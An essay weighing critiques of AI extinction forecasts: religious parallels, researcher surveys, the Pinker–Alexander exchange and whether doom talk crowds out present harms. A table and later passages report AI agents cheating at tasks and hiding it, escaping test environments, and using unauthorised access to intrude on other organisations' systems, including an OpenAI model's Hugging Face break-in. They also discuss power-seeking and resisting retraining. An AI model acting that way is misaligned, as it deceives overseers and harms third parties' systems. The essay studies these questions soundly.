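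In this community, a person's view on one question is also a poor guide to their other views, whereas members of a sect tend to share a whole set of opinions. Alexander wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and favours the kind of global pause that Kokotajlo recommends, but he opposes the call for employees to quit. Bengio, who came to the danger through academic computer science, supports that call. Sorting people into Aaronson's two camps would not have predicted who took which side.

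The way people write about Alexander is closer to religion. Buterin has counted him among his "top-five heroes" since his teens, and quotes Alexander's older essays at length to show that he has departed from them, much as believers argue over a teacher's early and late sayings. Pace reminds readers that heroes have flaws. But both men conclude that their hero is wrong, and Buterin's argument would be just as good if someone unknown had written the essays.

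SURA, as Alexander defines it, looks somewhat like a religious prohibition because it forbids people to take part in a wrong regardless of the results. Secular ethics has rules like this too. For example, many doctors refuse to assist at executions, even if someone less skilled will take their place. Alexander also opposes SURA, and may have defined it more strictly than most of its supporters would.

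What happens to people on the losing side would be the most revealing evidence. Pace says many people find Alexander's position "deeply distasteful and morally wrong", yet Alexander published it on the community's main forum, and Mowshowitz, Irving, Buterin and Pace all answered with arguments. But Alexander is too well known to be a good test. It would be more useful to know whether a junior researcher who defended Plan C, or one at Anthropic who defended SURA, later found it harder to get a grant or a job.

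## Does resembling a religion make the predictions less credible?

Critics who call the alignment movement a religion usually want people to take its forecast less seriously. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, explicitly argues that the resemblance justifies this. The student was 95% sure that predictions of AI catastrophe parallel religious stories and that this should make the predictions somewhat less credible, but didn't know how much less.

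The answer depends on why the resemblance might matter. A critic might distrust the predictions because religious longings produced them, because earlier predictions of the end of the world all failed, or because the people making today's predictions talk mostly to one another.

### Where the belief came from

August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist, said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreaming is not a reliable method, but benzene does have a ring structure. Anyone who rejected Kekulé's theory because it came from a daydream would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false.

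How someone came to a belief does matter when their belief is the main evidence for a claim. Suppose a friend tells you that the train leaves at nine, and you find out that he was reading last year's timetable. The train may still leave at nine, but his word is no longer evidence either way, because he would have told you the same thing whatever time was in this year's timetable.

We can ask the same question about AI: would these people expect a catastrophe even if the evidence pointed the other way? The suspicion of bias is strongest for Kurzweil, who predicts what he would most like to happen, including the new world and new bodies that Geraci found in the ancient apocalypses. It is weaker for Yudkowsky, who founded an institute to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and then decided, against his hopes, that it would probably kill everyone. Fear can also distort judgement, and a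 story in which a few clever people see the danger first flatters those people. But Bengio's bias ran the other way, since he says he dismissed the warnings for years because he loved his work.

Religious habits of thought may have influenced the details of the forecast more than the basic worry. People who grew up with stories about one all-powerful being may find it natural to imagine the danger as one vast mind that arrives suddenly. In a duller version, huge numbers of ordinary AI systems gradually take over the economy until humans have no say in it. People may have neglected this version because it makes a worse story. Someone who suspects this should doubt the single sudden mind more and take the duller version more seriously.

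Resembling a religion may, by itself, make the forecast of catastrophe only slightly less credible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks the forecast has a 20% chance of being true, and that the movement around it would have an 80% chance of showing religious features, such as prophets and scripture, if the forecast is false and a 60% chance if it is true. Both chances are high because people who think the world may end tend to band together and revere whoever noticed first, whether or not they are right. Seeing those features would then lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 16%.

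Among a hundred forecasts like this one, 20 would be true, and 12 of those would have religious features. So would 64 of the 80 false forecasts. That makes 76 forecasts with religious features, of which 12, or about 16%, would be true. A reader who notices the resemblance should therefore lower their estimate that the forecast is true from 20% to about 16%.

A critic could choose other numbers, but to bring the reader down from 20% to 5%, religious features would have to be nearly five times as common around false forecasts as around true ones. That seems unlikely, because well-founded fears attract these features too. Nuclear weapons are a real danger, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept a "Doomsday Clock" to warn of them since 1947.

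### The record of failed apocalypses

Everyone who named a past date for the end of the world was wrong. But as the student's essay points out, survivors will always find that every past forecast of extinction failed, because a correct one would leave no one to record it. The record of failure is therefore weaker evidence against new forecasts than it looks. It is still some evidence, because many prophets also promised events that people could have lived to see, such as the return of Christ.

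The record also depends on which past cases we compare the AI forecast with, which statisticians call the reference class. Prophecies based on scripture have a success rate of about zero, while specialists' warnings about dangers in their own field have a mixed record. Physicists who warned in the early 1940s that atomic weapons were coming were right, and so were the chemists who warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, was wrong. A pessimist might instead choose societies that met strangers with far better technology, as the Aztecs did in 1519, and those societies have fared very badly.

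The choice of reference class needs a reason, since one can get almost any answer by changing the class. Prophecies based on scripture failed because the method behind them had no connection with the events they predicted. A forecast based on how engineers train AI systems may also be badly wrong, but it would be for different reasons, even if the story is similar.

The student sensibly proposes testing the forecasters by whether they have made predictions that others could check and that came true. Climate scientists pass this test. The essay cites a review of 17 climate models from the last decades of the twentieth century, all of which correctly projected warming and 10 of which got the rate about right. AI researchers do much worse in the student's account. A British government report criticized them in 1973 for achieving far less than they had hoped, and Japan put $850 million into a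 "Fifth Generation" computing project that ended in disappointment in 1992.

Those researchers promised too much, but in recent years researchers have more often expected too little. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the student criticises, relied on a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a similar survey from 2023, in which the date for a comparable milestone was 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had estimated a year before. Researchers who move their estimate by 13 years in one year are not very good at forecasting, but they aren't continually postponing the date they predict.

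The comparison with climate science also mixes two kinds of prediction. The 17 models have a good record of predicting temperature, but no record of predicting whether warming could end humanity. Ord put that risk at about 0.1% over the next century, against 10% for AI. Likewise, predicting AI's abilities well would not show that anyone can predict its effects on us.

Aaronson granted that there was "some truth" in the comparison with religion, but answered that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. He gave the example of aeroplanes, which resemble the ancient dream of Icarus but actually exist. He expected AI to change civilisation at least as much as the internet had.

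Events in the four years since have mostly supported him. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would become much more capable can now point to AI systems that prove famous theorems, whereas a believer in 1840 who expected Christ to return in 1844 had nothing to show a doubter.

But this answers only part of the charge. Aaronson acknowledged that progress doesn't mean future AI systems will turn the earth into paperclips, or give us eternal life in a simulated utopia. Kurzweil could cite the same progress as evidence that paradise is coming. Predicting catastrophe from powerful AI also requires the separate arguments about goals and control, and faster chips or better proofs don't make those arguments any sounder.

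### Taking the community's word for it

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan makes a different objection, based on the Rationalists' history of salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science. He thinks this history matters now because people who came out of the community are asking the public to trust them about AI.

The resemblance is a reasonable cause for concern. Few people can judge for themselves whether a superintelligence would be controllable, so they have to decide whose judgment to trust. Because the community's researchers read the same books, work for the same few donors and often share houses, worry among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than the same worry among a hundred independent researchers.

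Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking the chance of catastrophe is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then learns that the AI safety community is very worried. If she thinks its members would be four times as likely to give this warning if the danger were real as if it were not, she should multiply the odds by four, which gives 4 to 19, or about 17%.

Later she reads about the members' insularity and decides that they would probably give the warning even if the danger weren't real, because they learned it from one another. She now thinks they are only 1.5 times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7%, so most of the earlier increase is gone. Her estimate is still slightly above 5% because unreliable testimony can be weak evidence for a claim without being evidence against it.

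Her neighbour, an engineer, also thinks the chance is 17%, but she reached that figure by studying the arguments and experiments herself. Learning that Rationalists share houses in Berkeley gives her almost no reason to change her mind, because she never relied on their word. The charge therefore matters most to people who defer to the community. These include many politicians, journalists and donors, as well as the student who joined a campus group and found the people who gave her the books convincing.

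Even an engineer who assesses the arguments directly can be misled. The community chose which arguments to develop and publicise, and a clever person who has spent fifteen years on one side of a question can make that side sound stronger than it is. Most of us have been persuaded by an argument and then by the opposite argument a week later. So it can be rational to hear a case for catastrophe, find no mistake in it, and change your mind only a little.

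When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to know what his colleagues believed. Insularity hardly weakens his testimony about their belief, but it does make the belief weaker evidence of the danger, because they may have got it from each other.

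### What other AI researchers think

One way to check an insular group's predictions is to ask people outside it. Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest published results, from a survey conducted in 2024. In that survey, mentioned earlier, over half of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

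AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains how Grace ran the 2023 survey and says the other surveys were very similar. Her team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, offered them about $50 each to take part, and told them only that the subject was the future of AI progress. About 15%, or 2,778 people, responded. The team asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some got that question, while others got a version limited either to the next hundred years or to disasters caused by a failure to control AI.

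According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered the general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Across the three versions, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the "over half" in 2024 may reflect only a small rise.

If 85% of the people you write to don't answer, those who do may be unusually worried. The same 2026 paper describes a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI that illustrates this problem. People who had chosen to attend answered a very similar question before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

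Grace answers this well by looking separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. They are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of fear of extinction, and few of them can have belonged to the AI safety community. Only about one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the subject.

The survey is therefore strong evidence against the idea that only members of a sect are worried, but much weaker evidence about how big the danger is. People who have barely thought about a risk may write "5%" to mean they can't rule it out. "Disempowerment" also covers outcomes in which everybody survives, and AI Impacts says some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments.

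The answers were also inconsistent. The median was 5% for the general question but 10% for one of the narrower versions, although a narrower disaster cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is across the group rather than in any one person's answers. Grace considers the forecasts rough estimates and thinks the right response is to investigate the danger rather than act on the exact numbers.

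Opinion seems to have moved towards concern more recently. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is one of the best-known critics of the forecast, which he has disputed since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him as saying that the forecasters share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the Rationalist and effective altruist communities. He said they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning by adding "one dubious assumption after another".

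The complaint about chains is a proper objection to their reasoning, unlike the remark about membership, which is about the people. To use invented numbers again, five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only about a 33% chance of all being true. The objection is weaker if there are several routes to a catastrophe, because the others would remain if one failed. A good outcome may also need several things to go right.

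In September 2026 Scott Alexander lost patience with Pinker and challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people feared AI only because they were male, and that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". If those were Pinker's only arguments, he would be committing the genetic fallacy.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, saying that debates reward performance rather than truth. He apologised for any offence, denied having called Alexander names, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the machine that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

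Pinker's main argument was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and eventually to something that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't know things about the world that nobody has observed or tested.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument did not require anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will at some point surpass humans. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability.

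He added evidence that intelligence behaves somewhat like one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. The AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

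Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker began doubting that AI would get much better. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a 2022 exchange in which Alexander was more impressed by GPT-3's abilities and Pinker by its blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two trophies. Alexander said that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

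GPT-4 could add the trophies. Alexander wrote that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

Pinker badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, partly because of his theory of intelligence. If it is fair to count failed predictions of apocalypse against the people who make them, it is also fair to count Pinker's failed predictions of stagnation against him. But those predictions were about AI's abilities, so their failure doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger. Likewise, Aaronson's correct forecast of progress doesn't show that the danger is real.

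Part of Pinker's argument also holds. A machine could be better than people at every mental task and still have to run an experiment to find out whether a new virus spreads. Unlike doing mathematics, taking over the world requires facts that aren't written down anywhere. Correlations between test scores don't show how much the need to gather those facts would slow a superintelligence down, or whether it would want power. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), the page for a podcast interview with Pinker, includes the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Alignment researchers usually answer that a machine could seek power without an innate desire for it, because power is useful for almost any goal.

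### Are the odds of doom meaningful?

In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the argument with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He quotes Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which run from one in five to one in three, and points out that they make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) praises in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

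There is a lot to be said for this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known people in the field:

| Person | Estimated chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% |

Some of these people mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of control, but that can't explain such a wide gap between their estimates. They have also read much of the same research. The estimates differ too much for most of them to be accurate.

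The wording of the question also matters. In 2023 Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but an estimate that might change a million-fold with the wording is too unreliable to base a treaty on.

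The best argument for using numbers is that we can't avoid guessing. Whether a government lets companies build superintelligence or bans it, it is acting on a guess about how large the danger is, even if nobody writes down a percentage. A written percentage at least lets other people see the guess and argue with it. A minister who hears "a real possibility" may come away with a very different idea from one who hears "10%", and has no figure to check that idea against.

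In the Rubio comparison, Pinker took Rubio's chances from a prediction market, and he evidently considers that number meaningful. The Republicans will choose a nominee in 2028, and over many elections one can check how often candidates with a 20% chance win. No one can check extinction forecasts this way, because extinction can't happen often enough. A forecaster can still build up a record on smaller questions, and Pinker himself told Alexander that bets should be about "verifiable predictions".

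### Which predictions can be tested?

The forecast of catastrophe is really several predictions, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep getting more capable. | Several years in which new models were no better than old ones | Models have gone from failing at simple sums to proving famous theorems. |
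| AI systems will sometimes pursue aims that their makers did not intend. | Capable agents that reliably kept to their instructions | Agents have broken out of test environments, cheated and hidden the cheating. |
| AI systems will seek lasting power because it is useful for other goals. | Agents that had the chance to gain lasting power and consistently ignored it | Agents have used access they were not supposed to use, mostly to finish or cheat at a task. |
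| People will be unable to correct a superintelligence. | A superintelligence that people did correct | Nobody has built one. |

Events have clearly confirmed the first prediction. The second also looks much better supported than it did when the main evidence was a boat going in circles in a video game. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, notes that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on other organisations' systems within a few months. The companies have different staff and training methods, so it is hard to blame the intrusions on one careless laboratory.

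Alignment researchers had said for years that systems like these would find ways round their instructions. This was a risky prediction, since the agents might have done as they were told, and it came true. That should raise a sceptic's opinion of the researchers. Their word now counts for more than the factor of 1.5 used in the earlier calculation, though nobody can say how much more.

The incidents are weaker evidence that AI systems would seek lasting power. An agent that breaks into a computer to cheat on a test has shown that it will ignore a rule to get a result, but not that it has long-term plans or would resist being retrained. Some researchers predict that more capable future systems with the same habits would develop such plans, because the plans would help them get results. Others predict that better training and ordinary security will deal with the habits first.

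Nobody can safely test the last prediction, that people could not correct a superintelligence, because by the time they learned it was true, it would be too late to use the information. Religious prophecies share this problem, but so do warnings about nuclear war. People who worry about nuclear war rely on what they can check, such as the number of warheads and the record of false alarms, and argue about the rest.

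Predictions with dates are easier to check. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker noted in late November that 2027, the authors' most likely year for AGI, was about six weeks away. If 2027 ends without AGI, that guess will have been wrong, but their later median estimates could still be right. If the early 2030s also pass without AGI, those medians will have been wrong too. According to Pinker, Alexander has given no date for his own odds of extinction, so reaching a particular year without extinction wouldn't prove him wrong.

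## How could talk of extinction crowd out present harms, and who gains from it?

Critics and defenders have argued since 2023 about whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms, often without offering any evidence.

### The quarrel over *Nature*'s editorial

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial against "doomsday talk". According to an extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The extract also complains that a narrow set of executives and technologists comes to dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social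 effects of AI, said the industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

Neither complaint is quite about attention. A government could go easy on AI companies because it wants to win a race, even if newspapers wrote about biased software every day. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* came closer that summer to explaining how crowding out could happen. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it, so popular subjects tend to become more popular. But limited attention only means that when extinction gains attention, some other subject loses it, and that subject could be football rather than biased software. Noema's examples of more pressing problems included climate change and pandemics.

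The academic paper *AI and the falling sky* argues that extinction makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from immediate threats. It also argues that technology leaders have conflicts of interest when they lead public debates on ethics.

The philosopher Huw Price made the best-known reply to *Nature* in two papers, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023) and *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). The second title is his slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers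 put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

With eight billion lives at stake, Price thinks we should want a far lower risk than that. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit. Someone who wants to set the danger of extinction aside therefore needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to keep looking at it. Similarly, an emergency department treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. In Price's view, *Nature* had no such case and impugned the motives of the worried scientists when it compared their concerns to "a magician's sleight of hand".

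Price is right that an editorial cannot dismiss a risk on so little evidence. But his rule covers only when we may ignore a danger, not how much newspaper space or research funding it should get. A risk of one in a thousand might deserve a serious programme, yet doubling its budget might achieve nothing. The rule also can't settle whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from anything else, which depends on how newspapers, donors and parliaments respond to them.

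### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Debate on this question had subsided somewhat when Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

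In the post where he gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September. It also cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI gained more importance for the public in a week than in the year before. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, attributes part of the surge to the company heads who then called for a slowdown. Coxon also gave interviews, and in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that the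 development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*.

This was more or less what Ball objected to in his column on 14 September. He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger had acted in good faith, but he was angry with the journalists, who he thought had not pressed the two men hard enough. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model, and nobody asked whether he had anything more to support his claim. Nobody seemed curious about where Hubinger's number came from either. Meanwhile, Ball argued, fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, breaches of artists' copyright and political deepfakes needed urgent legislation. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a specialist in science policy, who suggests that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen for these dangers even if nobody intends it to.

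In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a longer piece from October, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed, and says the real objection is to the framing rather than to anyone's probabilities. His September column gives a good example. Many reports on the Hugging Face break-in said the OpenAI model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead blamed the company's poor security, pointing out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

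The example doesn't fit the smokescreen theory very well, because the break-in was a present harm and it got enormous coverage. Ball's concern is that readers may have come away blaming the software instead of the company. Someone who only counted stories would miss this, and could reasonably count a story about the break-in under either extinction or present harms.

Lennard published her criticism on the same day as Ball's column. She found it suspicious that the chief executives called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms.

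The timing is weak evidence for Lennard's claim. Coxon, who started the episode, was not an executive with a data centre to protect. Johnston notes that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed slowing the pace in July, so the executives were taking up an idea that was popular among their staff. Opposition to data centres had also been growing for some time, so almost any date in 2026 would have looked suspicious. A better test would be whether data centres and classroom bans got less coverage in the following weeks than they otherwise would have.

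### Five kinds of crowding out

"Distraction" covers several different events, and each of them would leave different traces.

| Channel | What is scarce | What would count as evidence of crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People's time and their capacity to worry | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms than similar people who don't hear about it. |
| News coverage | Reporters, airtime and front pages | Editors run fewer or less prominent stories on present harms than they would have run without the warnings. |
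| Research | Trained people, doctoral places and computing power | People who would have studied bias or surveillance study catastrophic risk instead. |
| Funding | Donors' and governments' money | Grants for work on present harms shrink, or grow more slowly, because the money goes to catastrophic risk. |
| Law | Legislators' time and the votes they can assemble | A bill on present harms stalls or loses clauses because legislators turn to catastrophic risk. |

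Some of these things are much scarcer than others. A parliament sits for a limited number of days, so a committee that spends the spring on superintelligence has less time for software used in hiring. Worry may be less limited. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may become more suspicious of the chatbot their child uses. The University of Zurich describes survey experiments in which people remained aware of present threats when they read apocalyptic warnings.

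Whether funding alignment takes money from work on AI's present harms depends mainly on what the donor would have funded otherwise. A philanthropist who moves a million dollars from malaria nets to alignment may have made a terrible mistake, but has taken nothing from the study of bias. If the million came from a university's fund for research on AI and society, it could have paid for that study.

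Evidence about one channel doesn't settle what happens in the others. In 2023 Joy Buolamwini, whose tests of face-classification software appear earlier, argued that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. A survey of the public cannot refute that, because voters might be as angry about fraud as ever while legislators are busy with something else. Likewise, a single stalled bill would not show that the public had lost interest.

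### Shares, levels and the missing comparison

People on both sides often quote a number that seems to settle the question but doesn't. Suppose a country's newspapers publish 100 stories about AI in one year, 40 of them about present harms. The next year, after a wave of warnings about extinction, they publish 200, 60 of them about present harms.

Present harms have fallen from 40% of the coverage to 30%, but the amount of coverage they get has grown by half, so a critic who cites the share and a defender who cites the amount are both telling the truth. The amount probably matters more to a victim of a biased program who wants people to know about it. The share may matter more to a campaigner who wants a minister to put bias first, because it affects what the minister takes "the AI problem" to be.

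Whether the warnings crowded anything out depends on what the newspapers would have published in the second year without them. Neither number measures that, and the bottom two rows of this table show two possibilities.

| | All stories about AI | Stories about present harms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Second year, with the warnings | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Second year without the warnings, if AI was becoming a big story anyway | 150 | 75 | 50% |
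| Second year without the warnings, if the warnings caused most of the growth | 120 | 48 | 40% |

If AI was becoming a big story anyway, present harms got 15 fewer stories than they would have without the warnings, even though their coverage rose. If the warnings caused most of the growth, present harms got 12 more stories than they would have otherwise, even though their share of coverage fell. The published stories are the same in both cases, so counting them can't show which explanation is right.

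Researchers can't observe what the year would have been like without the warnings, but they could approximate it using Coxon's resignation, which hardly anyone expected. They could compare coverage of AI fraud, for example, in the weeks before and after the resignation, both in countries where newspapers covered it heavily and in countries where they barely mentioned it. If fraud coverage fell only in the first group, that would be decent evidence of crowding out. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the two groups of countries may differ in other ways, and the executives' statements followed so quickly that their effect would be hard to separate from that of the resignation.

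### What the newspapers covered

Political scientists have thought for decades that news coverage has more influence on which subjects people think about than on what they think about them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) mentions Swedish research in which issues that got more coverage came to seem more important to the public over time. So if extinction did take over the news, it could affect public concern too.

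Talk of extinction had not taken over news coverage of AI by late 2024. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could belong to several categories.

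| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

About 1,200 articles mentioned existential risks. Even if each had replaced an article about a present harm, coverage of present harms would have shrunk by roughly one article in fourteen. Direct replacement in this sample can't have been larger than that. But the count doesn't measure how prominent the subject was, because it treats a front-page article the same as one on page 30.

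Lennard could find some support in the bottom row. Extinction got almost four times as much coverage as AI's effects on the environment, which include those of the data centres she worries about. But societal risks got 27 times as much coverage as the environment, so if something was crowding it out, it was more likely stories about jobs and elections.

The percentages are inexact. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. When they checked the language model's labels against their own on 1,060 examples, they found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found significant differences in coverage between countries for every category of risk except privacy and security.

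Allaham and colleagues pooled nearly three years, so their totals don't show what happened when the warnings became more prominent in 2023. Bruinsma and colleagues followed a much smaller set of articles over time. They searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces mentioning AI between 2000 and October 2023, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three readers judged whether each piece was mainly about a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, pieces about near-term risks increased the most, and pieces about long-term risks increased only modestly.

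That is the opposite of what a simple version of the distraction hypothesis predicts, at least for Swedish opinion pages. The Swedish study also bears on *Nature*'s other complaint, that executives were dominating the debate. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, while people from companies wrote 15, and another four jointly with academics. But 74 articles is not many, and the study stops seven months after the first big open letter.

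*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that alarming language did become more common in news coverage. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards, and warnings became up to three times as common. Much of this language was vague. More articles referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying them, so a reader could think of either fraud or robots. None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026, when talk of extinction was far more common than in any period they examined.

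### Advertising, diversion and capture

Many critics add that AI companies talk about extinction because they benefit from it. In his October essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander separates three versions of this claim. In the first, the warning is an advertisement, since software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running an office. In the second, it diverts attention from harms such as plagiarism, because newspapers have limited space. He thinks the most popular version is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. Here, the warning might persuade governments to trust only a few well-connected companies with AI and ban everyone else from developing it.

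People with different politics worry about regulatory capture. Writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Noah thinks Donald Trump is a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

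Whether a safety law shuts out smaller rivals depends heavily on its details. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for safety tests that cost $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the tests and might be glad to, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to close. If the law applied only to the largest developers, it would burden the large company but not the start-up.

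Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Besides the surveys, he cites people who risked or gave up money to give their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

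Alexander's second reason is that the executives were worried long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. Lastly, Alexander thinks it would be "incredibly dumb" for companies to give such warnings as a corporate plot.

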